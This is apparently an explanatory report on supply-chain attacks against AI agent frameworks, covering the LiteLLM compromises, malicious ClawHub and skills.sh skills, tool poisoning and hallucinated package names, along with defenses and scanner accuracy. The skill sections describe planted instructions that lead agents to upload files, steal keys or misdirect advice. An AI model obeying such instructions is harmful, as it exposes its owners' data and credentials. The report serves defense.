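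People downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version. If the same share applied to Agent Framework, about 70 of its 159 downloads would have taken the newest version. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attack may have exposed credentials from 2,500 organizations.

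Many of those affected had installed LiteLLM only indirectly, through an agent framework or tool server that required it without specifying a version. The attack didn't reach people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image used fixed versions.

Public review caught the malware in litellm 1.82.8, but with difficulty. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch describes how it first reported the malware as an outside user of the library. Someone using the owner's account soon closed the public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that attackers very likely controlled the account. PyPI still received 13 reports. Anyone who finds a malicious release should therefore report it to the registry as well as the project, because attackers may control the project's own channels.

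#### The second attack, in October

After March, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline and stopped relying on a long-lived publishing token, but attackers still got malicious code into version 1.107.0 on October 21.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and took a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, count three stolen GitHub tokens in total.

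In the LiteLLM compromise, the attacker pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository, and the pipeline built, signed and published the result, as Neely (2026) recounts in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that stolen tokens also allowed the attacker to approve the release. Requiring a second person's approval does little if an attacker can steal that person's token too. Approval with a physical security key would be harder to fake.

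The malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to the times in Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Martin reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could reach. The official Docker images, including the one labeled "latest", were also malicious this time, so users of those images, who had been safe in March, were at risk.

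### Attacks that spread from package to package

Stolen publishing credentials let an attacker move from one project to the next, and some attackers have automated this. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud searched developers' machines for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version infected hundreds more that November.

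A successor called CanisterWorm spread through npm in March 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links it to the campaign that began with Trivy and later reached LiteLLM. In June, attackers put malicious files in Microsoft's repositories, and some of the files ran as soon as a developer opened the repository's folder in a code editor. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories in response, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. StepSecurity found that the attackers used the account of a contributor whose credentials had already been used in an attack on PyPI in May.

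Such a worm grows if each infected package infects more than one other on average. Suppose four package maintainers install an infected release before the registry removes it, half of them have a usable token on their machines, and each token can be used to publish three packages. One infected package then infects 4 × ½ × 3 = 6 more, and the fifth round infects thousands. If only one in ten of those maintainers still installs new releases immediately, the figure falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out. Waiting before installing therefore protects other people too, especially when package maintainers do it.

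### How far the dependencies go

A direct dependency is a package that a program lists by name. Each of these can require other packages, called indirect dependencies, which form a tree. If every package required five others, three levels would contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 packages, though real trees are smaller because many branches share packages.

A short list of requirements can be misleading. Agent Framework 1.26.0, for example, lists one required package, the framework's core, with all its optional parts. SafeDep identified four of these parts as packages that the suspicious account could also publish, and each has its own dependencies. To count all the dependencies, a user can generate a lock file, which lists every package in an installation.

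*Small World with High Risks*, a 2019 study of npm dependency trees by Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and up to 40% of all packages relied on code with a known vulnerability.

Those figures come from 2018 and describe npm as a whole, not agent frameworks. Registries have since tightened their rules, and since the start of 2024 PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes. But the attack on LiteLLM still succeeded, because the attackers used a token instead of logging in. LiteLLM's download figures show that one package can still give access to a large part of an ecosystem.

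Each package in the dependency tree adds risk. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release is about 0.8% for 79 packages and 5% for 500. A maintainer who removes a dependency that does very little reduces the risk for every user of the framework, and the protection requires no further work.

### Flawed code that never runs

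Most problems in dependencies are accidental. In 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called BadHost in Starlette, a Python web server library that many AI agents rely on. An attacker could get past some security checks by sending a request with a malformed address field. TechRadar's *Worrying open-source security issue 'BadHost' could affect millions of AI agents* reports that vulnerable copies were still common after version 1.0.1 fixed the flaw.

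A flawed copy exposes a program to attack only if some path through the program leads to the flawed code. A program that includes Starlette but never starts a web server, for example, can't receive the malformed request.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch studied about three million packages in Maven, the main registry for Java, in 2023. They collected each package's full dependency tree and traced which functions could call which others, to compare how many packages had a vulnerable dependency with how many could run the flawed code. When they included indirect dependencies, about a third of the packages counted as vulnerable. Fewer than 1% of all packages had a chain of function calls leading to the flawed code, so at most about one in thirty of the packages counted as vulnerable could run it.

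Maintainers can use reachability to decide which flaws to fix first, but they shouldn't ignore warnings about flaws that look unreachable. Python and JavaScript programs often choose which function to call while they run, which makes chains of calls harder to trace than in Java. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts can also use any installed package, including parts the framework never calls, so a flaw that looks unreachable in an ordinary program may be reachable in an agent.

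A malicious release can do harm even if an application never calls the package's code. The malicious code in Agent Framework and in one of LiteLLM's March versions ran whenever Python started, whether or not any program used the package.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!*. Across 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for models with downloadable weights. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

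When the researchers repeated a prompt that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore learn which names are worth registering by asking a model the questions programmers ordinarily ask.

The models in this study are now several generations old, so the rates may be out of date. The risk also depends on who installs the package, since a programmer may notice an unfamiliar name, while an agent with shell access can install and run the package within seconds. Telling the agent to check that the package exists helps only until an attacker registers the name. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects every day, too many to vet by hand before people can install them.

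A more reliable rule is to let an agent install only packages already in the project's lock file and require a person to approve additions. That person should check that the upstream project's documentation links to the package, and look at the package's age and history. For experiments, the agent can use a sandbox that contains no keys.

### What each control would have stopped

The two LiteLLM attacks and the one on Agent Framework took different routes, so they make a useful test of the usual defenses.

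| Control | Agent Framework, November | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version locks | Protected users who didn't update that evening | Protected users who didn't update that day | Protected users who didn't update that day |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Unknown, because the cause is unconfirmed | Would have left no long-lived token to steal | Didn't help, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |
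| Signed build records | Would have helped only if genuine releases had them | Could have exposed the direct upload | Didn't help, because the pipeline signed the release |
| Ingredient list | Finds affected copies afterward | Finds affected copies afterward | Finds affected copies afterward |
| Waiting period of one day | Would have avoided both versions | Would have avoided both versions | Would have avoided the PyPI package |

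#### Exact version locks

A lock file records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the package file. If the package file changes, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers, such as the one Python's `pip freeze` command produces, isn't a lock file because it has no checksums.

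A full lock file protects users from malicious new releases of a package's dependencies, which fixing the version of that package alone does not. Microsoft advises users to stay on agent-framework 1.26.0 or fix the exact versions of the parts they need. But SafeDep points out that version 1.26.0 accepts new releases of four related packages, all of which the suspicious account could still publish on November 18. A fresh installation of 1.26.0 could therefore have brought in a malicious release of one of them.

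Locking versions protects users only until the next update, and a tool that updates the locks as soon as a release appears removes most of the benefit. Locking can also keep a flawed dependency in place. If a framework requires one exact version of Starlette, its users can't install a fixed version until the framework changes its requirement. It is therefore better for a framework to accept a range of versions and publish a tested lock file. A company that runs the finished program can then use the lock file and replace a single entry in an emergency.

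#### Short-lived credentials and signed records

An ordinary publishing token works until someone cancels it, so a thief can use it weeks later. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the registry gives the project's release job a token that soon expires. The project then has no permanent token to steal, which would have blocked the route attackers used at LiteLLM in March. A malicious scanner running inside the release job might still misuse the temporary token, so scanning and publishing should run in separate jobs.

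A signed build record lets others verify which pipeline produced a file. If earlier releases have such a record and a new one doesn't, something may be wrong. Agent Framework's users couldn't use this check because even the genuine version 1.26.0 had no record on PyPI. In October, a malicious LiteLLM package had a genuine signature. A valid signature shows only that the file came from the official pipeline, so someone would have had to compare the package with the project's real source code to catch the attack.

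PyPI also advises maintainers to pin the versions of the tools in their pipelines and to identify each version by a hash of its contents instead of a label, because an attacker who controls a tool's repository can move a label such as "v2" to malicious code. It recommends that a person approve each release.

For maintainers, cancelling leaked keys is at least as important as any of these measures. The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM knew it had published but left active for five months, and nothing in the later pipeline compensated for that delay.

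#### Ingredient lists

A software bill of materials lists every component in a program and its version. When the owner learns of a malicious release, they can search one list instead of examining every machine, although the list doesn't prevent an attack. It has to describe what is actually installed and cover containers and build servers as well as the main program. Companies should also keep old lists, since a build server may have installed a malicious version and deleted it ten minutes later along with everything else.

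### Waiting without missing urgent fixes

A waiting period prevents a new release from being installed until it has been public for a set number of days. PyPI's two main installers, pip and uv, support waiting periods. The recent attacks are a strong reason to use one.

| Malicious releases | Time until PyPI blocked them |
|---|---|
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes and 8 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
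| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The same campaign reached the Telnyx package three days after LiteLLM. A one-day wait would have avoided every release in the table, but the table leaves out attacks that nobody caught quickly. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about a month, so even a seven-day wait would not have stopped it. Attackers can also adapt by writing code that does nothing suspicious for the first week.

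Scanners can find malware in new packages even if every user waits to install them. SafeDep and Endor Labs both caught the Agent Framework releases this way. But the first report of the LiteLLM attack in March came from a user, so some attacks would probably last longer if everyone waited.

More seriously, a waiting period also delays security fixes. Attackers reached Sysdig's decoy Langflow servers 20 hours after the advisory. Someone with a strict seven-day rule would have remained open to attack for another 148 hours. Users of fast-moving projects also fall behind on releases. At OpenClaw's pace before version 2.0, a user who waited a week was usually about three releases out of date.

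A rough calculation shows why security fixes should have their own route. Suppose a framework and its dependencies publish 1,000 releases a year, 20 of which fix urgent flaws. Suppose also that one release in 10,000 is malicious and that each malicious release stays available for two and a half hours. An owner who installs updates once a day has about a 10% chance of updating while a given malicious release is available.

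| Rule | Chance of installing a malicious release in a year | Added delay for each urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| Install everything at the next daily check | 1% | None |
| Wait seven days for everything | Close to zero | Seven days |
| Wait seven days, except for urgent fixes | 0.02% | None |

Letting urgent fixes skip the waiting period keeps nearly all the protection, because they make up only 2% of releases. Waiting helps even more on a build server that installs the newest versions every hour, because the server would otherwise pick up every malicious release. Installing them all raises its yearly risk from 1% to about 10%.

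The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as urgent fixes are a small share of releases and attackers can't easily pass off malicious releases as urgent fixes. The Agent Framework attack shows how they could do so, since someone who had heard that version 1.26.1 was malicious could easily have mistaken 1.26.2 for the fix.

The exception should therefore depend on a security advisory, not on a high version number or a release note that mentions security. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update tools, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. But they can do so only if they have data showing that the update fixes a flaw, and GitHub doesn't send automatic warnings for advisories it hasn't reviewed. An owner who relies on the automatic exception may wait a full week for a fix that the project has already announced, so it is worth subscribing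 to the framework's own advisories as well.

When an urgent advisory appears, the owner can follow these steps:

1. Check the ingredient list to see whether the flawed version is installed, and whether strangers can reach the program.
2. Confirm the fixed version in a second place, such as the project's repository or a public vulnerability database.
3. Install only that version of that package, and leave the waiting period in force for everything else.
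4. Run it first in a test environment that holds no real keys.
5. Update the lock file, restart the program and confirm the version that is running.

If the second step fails, disconnecting the program from the internet is safer than installing an unconfirmed release or leaving the flaw exposed. For routine updates, a three-day wait, which PyPI uses as its example, seems a reasonable starting point. A longer wait makes sense for a machine that holds publishing keys, because a malicious release installed there could spread to everyone who installs the project's packages. Containers need a separate rule, because a waiting period for Python packages wouldn't have stopped anyone from downloading LiteLLM's malicious "latest" image in October.

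## Vetting skills, plugins and tool servers

Version locks, build records and waiting periods mainly protect against tampered package files. They do less against a malicious skill, which can be an unaltered plain text file that its author published openly.

### Harm without harmful code

An agent follows the instructions in a skill's SKILL.md file using its own permissions, so the skill can reach every file, account and command that the agent can.

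*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarizes spreadsheets, then tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for validation. The skill needs no code to do this, so a code scanner would not detect it.

A skill's instructions and code can also look harmless separately but do harm together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which sounds sensible. The script sends a file to a server, as many useful scripts do. A reviewer has to read both to notice that the skill sends every edited presentation to a stranger.

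Plugins and tool servers carry different risks.

| Extension | What it is | How it can do harm | How it can change after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts | The model follows the instructions, or the agent runs a script | Through an update, or by downloading new instructions while it runs |
| Plugin | Code inside OpenClaw's Gateway process | It can do anything the Gateway can, without involving the model | Through an update to the plugin or its dependencies |
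| Tool server | A separate program that offers tools | It misuses the data it receives, or misleads the model | Through an update, or at any time if it runs on someone else's machine |

### ClawHub and its malicious skills

In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). At the start of February, the security company Koi reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

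The ClawHavoc skills had ordinary names and professional-looking documentation. The documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware that stole passwords and keys. Two malicious skills outside the campaign were harder to spot. They had hundreds of lines of working code, plus one line that opened a backdoor whenever someone ran a search.

The fake prerequisite is by far the most common trick. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found it in 607 of 703 malicious skills (86%) from public ClawHub repositories. Users would have avoided most of these attacks by installing an extra program only if its maker's website confirmed that the skill needed it.

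OpenClaw responded by sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw asks users to report suspicious behavior by email. It called the scanning "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain English matches no virus signature.

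Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for skills that got through between February and May, and reported five in June. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite that Koi had described months earlier. One hid its malware in a file padded to 22 MB, larger than many scanners will read. The other two contained no malware. One steered financial advice toward links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its publisher could profit from a token launch.

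OpenClaw deleted all five. Malware scanners understandably missed the two financial schemes, but the fake prerequisite was a known pattern by then. Five cases can't show how often screening fails, because nobody knows how many others Unit 42 didn't find.

#### What has changed since June

On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA and added that company's scanner, SkillSpector. An AI reviewer called ClawScan now uses the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own code rules, and the publisher's history, to classify each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Every skill also gets a card listing its publisher and what it can do. By November, according to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub was also using a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

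OpenClaw reported that ClawScan had classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. A warning that appears on 38% of skills is of little use, because users will probably learn to ignore it.

Public review of skills is limited. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in three months, from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, and that 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. During those months, the public GitHub archive of ClawHub's skills also went offline, and the site stopped showing the text of comments. Users can still read a skill before they install it, but outsiders no longer have a convenient record of earlier versions or other users' complaints.

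Attackers have also targeted skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. In August, The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* described copies of real skills that stayed harmless while they gained users, then received an update with instructions to look for passwords and keys. One group of these skills had 1.7 million installations, but that figure counts downloads rather than victims.

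A campaign called TrojanPony has spread "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. Each copy contains a genuine, signed Notepad++ updater that loads a malicious file placed next to it. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public repositories still held the files on November 26, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh and had passed three security audits.

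Some directories don't scan at all. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 1% to about 20%. The highest date from ClawHub's first weeks. The security company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analyzed, according to Unit 42. Another company, Antiy, counted 1,184 malicious skills by February 5, which *SkillGate* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of those listed.

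Other researchers found much lower figures. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely malicious. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 in a much larger collection, and they cite the security company Snyk's count of 76. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Trust No Skill*, used software to compare each skill's described behavior with its actual behavior.

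| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiy's count, in *SkillGate* | Not stated | 1,184 malicious | About 20% |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42's report | An early sample | Skills with malicious content | About 17% |
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 12% |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious | Just under 8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | 2,490 with suspected multi-step attacks | 5% |
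| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk, in Zhao and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 confirmed malicious | 0.9% |
| OpenClaw, June | 67,453 | 206 judged malicious | 0.3% |

The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for much of the spread. Without its 335 skills, Koi's first count would have been 6 of 2,522, or 0.2%. The remaining 2,522 skills are close in number to the sample in *ClawdPwned*, so the ICLR audit may have taken place after ClawHub removed most of the campaign.

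ClawHub also grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 in about two weeks, so Antiy's 1,184 would have been 41% of the registry at the start of that period and 11% at the end. A share of 20% fits a registry of about 5,900 skills.

Many malicious skills are copies of each other. One of the twelve accounts behind Antiy's total published 677 malicious skills. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, only 193 were left, and they could confirm malicious intent in 148. A count of listings shows how likely a user is to come across a malicious skill, but it overstates the number of separate attacks.

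How a study defines a problem affects its figures just as much. Snyk found some security problem in 37% of its sample and a critical one in 13%, but a malicious payload in only 2%. Its critical category includes downloads from unfamiliar GitHub users, which may be careless rather than hostile. Wu and colleagues found that 80% of skills did something other than what they declared, mostly because of poor documentation. Their 5% figure covers skills that software flagged for review, not confirmed attacks. Even confirmed labels can be doubtful. An earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, but Yang and colleagues agreed on only 95 of them.

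The best estimate seems to be that between 0.3% and 1% of ClawHub listings were malicious in mid-2026. Someone searching for a wallet tracker ran a much higher risk than this average suggests, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above the real ones, and 111 of those skills posed as cryptocurrency tools.

### How often scanners are wrong

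Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the scanners can use a language model, and the table gives their results with whichever of three models worked best overall.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own code rules | 7% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | 85% | 50% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86% | 8% |
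| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 94% | 22% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 95% | 18% |
| skill-vetter | 93% | 6% |

ClawHub's own rules caught only 66 of the 886 malicious skills but never flagged a harmless one. They are therefore suitable for blocking skills automatically, but a skill that passes them isn't necessarily safe. The best scanner overall, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that guides an agent through a review. It cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with the small model Qwen3.6. Switching to the more expensive GPT-5.4 didn't help. It cost 51 cents per skill and flagged 31% of harmless skills.

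Access to passwords, settings or local files caused the most false alarms. Scanners flagged one phone-calling skill because it sent its API key to the service that issued the key, which is a normal part of logging in.

AI-Infra-Guard missed a malicious skill 412 times across the three models, and in 324 of those cases it had detected the problem and then dismissed it. Users should therefore read a scanner's findings as well as its verdict, since a report that ends with a pass may still contain an important warning.

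A scanner's results also depend on who tests it and how. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced the scanner SkillFortify, reports that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, which had been generated for the test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports that, on a different collection, SkillFortify caught 55% of malicious skills and flagged 42% of harmless ones.

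In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills (67%), compared with 18% in the table. That test counted a skill as flagged if the scanner rated it "unsafe", whereas Yang and colleagues required at least one high-severity finding. Anyone who uses a scanner must also choose a threshold, and the default may not suit them.

Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on ClawHub with human reviewers and found that each scanner flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers had concerns about. The reviewers also objected to privacy and financial risks, so these figures don't measure how much malware the scanners missed. The study covered only 276 skills.

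Running a skill may be a better way to detect harm than reading it. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a tool that runs a skill in a decoy environment and checks whether a harmful effect disappears when the skill is switched off. In its developers' own test, the tool caught 96% of harmful skills on one collection and flagged fewer than 5% of harmless ones.

#### What a warning or a pass means

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 2% are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

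| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the flagged skills, 180/670, or about 27%, are malicious. Of the skills that pass, 20/9,330 are, or about 0.2%. In general, if a share *p* of all skills is malicious, the scanner catches a share *d* of them and it flags a share *f* of harmless skills, then the malicious share of flagged skills is

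pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The answer depends heavily on *p*. With the same scanner, about 71% of flagged skills would be malicious at Koi's first estimate of 12%, but only 5% would be at OpenClaw's 0.3%. At the lower rate, reviewers would have to examine about 20 flagged skills to find a malicious one.

At a 0.2% risk per skill, someone who installs 20 skills that passed would have about a 4% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. The real risk may well be higher, because this calculation is based on random misses, whereas attackers can test a skill against public scanners before publishing it.

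### Tool servers

A tool server can harm a user without giving the model any malicious instructions. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark hadn't published it. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. Researchers at Koi discovered this in September 2025.

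Many of the usual defenses wouldn't have helped. The agent needed permission to send email, and the copies left through Postmark's own service, so a list of permitted connections wouldn't have stopped them. Users who had locked an earlier version and compared the update with it could have seen the new line. A test message would also have revealed the extra recipient to anyone who checked Postmark's sending log.

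Honest mistakes are common too. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source tool servers and found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2%. It also found signs of tool poisoning, meaning tool descriptions that contain instructions to manipulate the model, in 5.5%. Some of these scanner results are probably false alarms. The projects scored well on activity and upkeep, which suggests that an active, well-maintained project can still be unsafe.

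If a tool server runs on another company's machines, the user can't lock the version or see when the code changes. Running an open-source server locally avoids this. Otherwise, it is best to send the server only data the user would be willing to give the company.

### Admitting an extension

The same procedure works for skills, plugins and tool servers, though some steps are harder for plugins.

| Step | What to do | Reasons to reject the extension |
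|---|---|---|
| Check the source | Follow a link from the publisher's own website | Only a copy or an "improved" version is available |
| Read it | Read all instructions, tool descriptions and scripts | It requires an unrelated program or contains unreadable text |
| Fix the version | Save the exact files and install from that copy | It downloads new instructions or code each time it runs |
| Restrict its permissions | Allow only the files, commands and accounts the task needs | The task doesn't explain the access it needs |
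| Test it without real credentials | Run it in a sandbox with invented files and keys | It contacts an address that its documentation doesn't mention |
| Review every update | Compare the new files with the saved copy and test again | New access has no clear purpose |

Checking the source comes first because it takes a minute and would have exposed both postmark-mcp and the TrojanPony copies. The name on a listing isn't enough, since Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports misuse of publisher names there.

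A reviewer can list each step in a skill that reads data, sends data or runs a command, and ask why the task needs it. With the PowerPoint skill, this turns up the backup script and the address inside it. An AI model can help review long files, but it should have no access to tools or private data while it reads, because the skill may contain instructions aimed at the model. If the skill is only a page of instructions, rewriting it may be quicker than checking it.

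Pinning an extension's version doesn't help if the extension gets its instructions from outside the package. The commission-earning skill that Unit 42 found would download a list of links from its publisher's server before every answer, so the publisher could change the skill's advice without releasing an update.

A skill has no permissions of its own, so the owner has to restrict the agent that loads it. In OpenClaw, that means switching on the sandbox and command approvals. Giving each risky skill its own agent limits the damage further. These measures can't contain a plugin, because it runs inside the Gateway. An owner who doesn't fully trust a plugin can run it in a second copy of OpenClaw, on a physical or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable.

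During the test, the tester should use every feature and record all outgoing connections, since the backdoor in Koi's two unusual skills opened only during a search. A fake password file makes good bait. If the tester gives the PowerPoint skill a fake presentation to edit, the log will show the upload. A test can't catch an extension that turns malicious in a later update, as the copies on skills.sh did, so automatic updates should be off. An urgent security fix still needs a review, but the reviewer can start with the changed lines.

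Most companies can't say which skills their employees already use, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. A company can keep a short list of approved extensions and store copies of them on its own server, so that each employee doesn't have to repeat the review.

Removing a malicious skill from a registry, like removing a package, leaves users' copies in place, so someone should periodically compare the installed extensions with the registry and find out why any have disappeared from it. Deleting the installed copy may not be enough. Unit 42 notes that some early ClawHub skills set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. The owner should therefore rebuild the environment and replace the keys, as after a malicious package release.

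## Choosing a framework and checking its upkeep

An extension can pass every check and still run inside a neglected framework. Before adopting a framework, a user can look at public signs of how well it is maintained.

| Sign | What to check | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and downloads | The trend over several months | They show attention, which makes it likelier that someone finds flaws, but they are weak evidence of safety |
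| Active maintainers | How many people merged changes and published releases in the past three months | It shows whether the project depends on one person |
| Advisory history | Dates, severity and repeated causes | It shows that people look for flaws and the project publishes them, but not how many remain |
| Time to fix | Days from report to release, and reports still open | It is good evidence of how the project responds, but outsiders rarely see when a private report arrived |
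| Outside audit | The date, the version and the parts covered | It is strong evidence for that code, but loses value with each large release |
| Older versions | Which versions still get security fixes, and when the last one came out | It shows whether users can get fixes without new features |
| Default settings | Who can reach a fresh installation, and what it can do | It is direct evidence, because the user can test it |
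| Release records | Whether the registry shows which pipeline built each package | They help against stolen tokens, but less if attackers control the pipeline |

The number of maintainers is easy to confuse with the number of contributors. OpenClaw 2.0 had 933 contributors, but a framework's contributors can't release an urgent fix if the only person with publishing rights is away.

### Do security ratings predict fewer flaws?

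The best-known automated rating is the Scorecard, launched in November 2020 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group sponsored by the Linux Foundation. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 checks of a project's GitHub repository, each scored from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk checks, 5 for medium-risk checks and 2.5 for low-risk checks.

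One check is critical, eight are high-risk, five are medium and four are low-risk, so the weights add up to 105. A project that got zero on the critical check and full marks on everything else would still score 10 × 95/105, or about 9.0. The critical check looks for automated jobs that handle outsiders' code or text unsafely, the general kind of weakness that Cline had. Users should therefore read the individual marks as well as the overall score.

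*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) was the first test of whether the score predicts vulnerabilities, and it covered 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI. Surprisingly, higher scores were associated with more reported vulnerabilities, by half a vulnerability for each extra point on the overall score. The overall score explained only about 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages, and the best model using individual checks explained 12%.

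This is probably because closely watched projects also report more flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that heavy use leads to more testing, attacks and reports. Their sample contained only packages with at least one known vulnerability, so it couldn't show whether good practices keep some packages free of them.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) used a much larger sample of 146,951 npm projects. It counted only open vulnerabilities, whether in a project's own code or in its dependencies, and accounted for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. This time, projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies faster.

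The results for vulnerable dependencies were less encouraging. When Zahan and Williams compared similar projects, those with above-median scores took about 75 days longer to replace a vulnerable dependency. The average was 1,085 days across the 15% of projects with data. The delay appeared mainly in older, smaller projects with few contributors. Among larger, newer and more popular projects, which more closely resemble the leading agent frameworks, those with high scores replaced vulnerable dependencies faster.

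Individual checks also gave mixed results. Projects that reviewed code before merging it had more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because their reviewers found more. Projects had fewer known vulnerabilities if they were actively maintained, locked their dependencies or had rules protecting the main branch.

The link between high scores and few open vulnerabilities may exist partly because one of the 18 checks lowers the score of any project with open vulnerabilities. The study also covered projects at a single point in time, so it can't show whether good practices came before good results.

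The two studies are compatible if well-run projects report more flaws over the years but leave fewer of them unfixed. A user comparing frameworks should therefore give more weight to unfixed vulnerabilities than to the total number of advisories.

No published study appears to have tested the Scorecard on agent frameworks. The closest available work, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), examined how 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars test their code. Of these projects, 42 were agents that automate software development. The study did not examine whether a rating predicts a project's flaws.

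The Scorecard also leaves out much of what matters for an agent. None of its checks covers whether commands run in a sandbox, who can give the agent orders or what it can do after a prompt injection. The check for signed releases gave no result for 97.7% of the npm projects, largely because it looks for releases on GitHub, while most developers publish through the npm registry. Another check requires a project to be at least 90 days old, and OpenClaw was only about two months old when it became famous.

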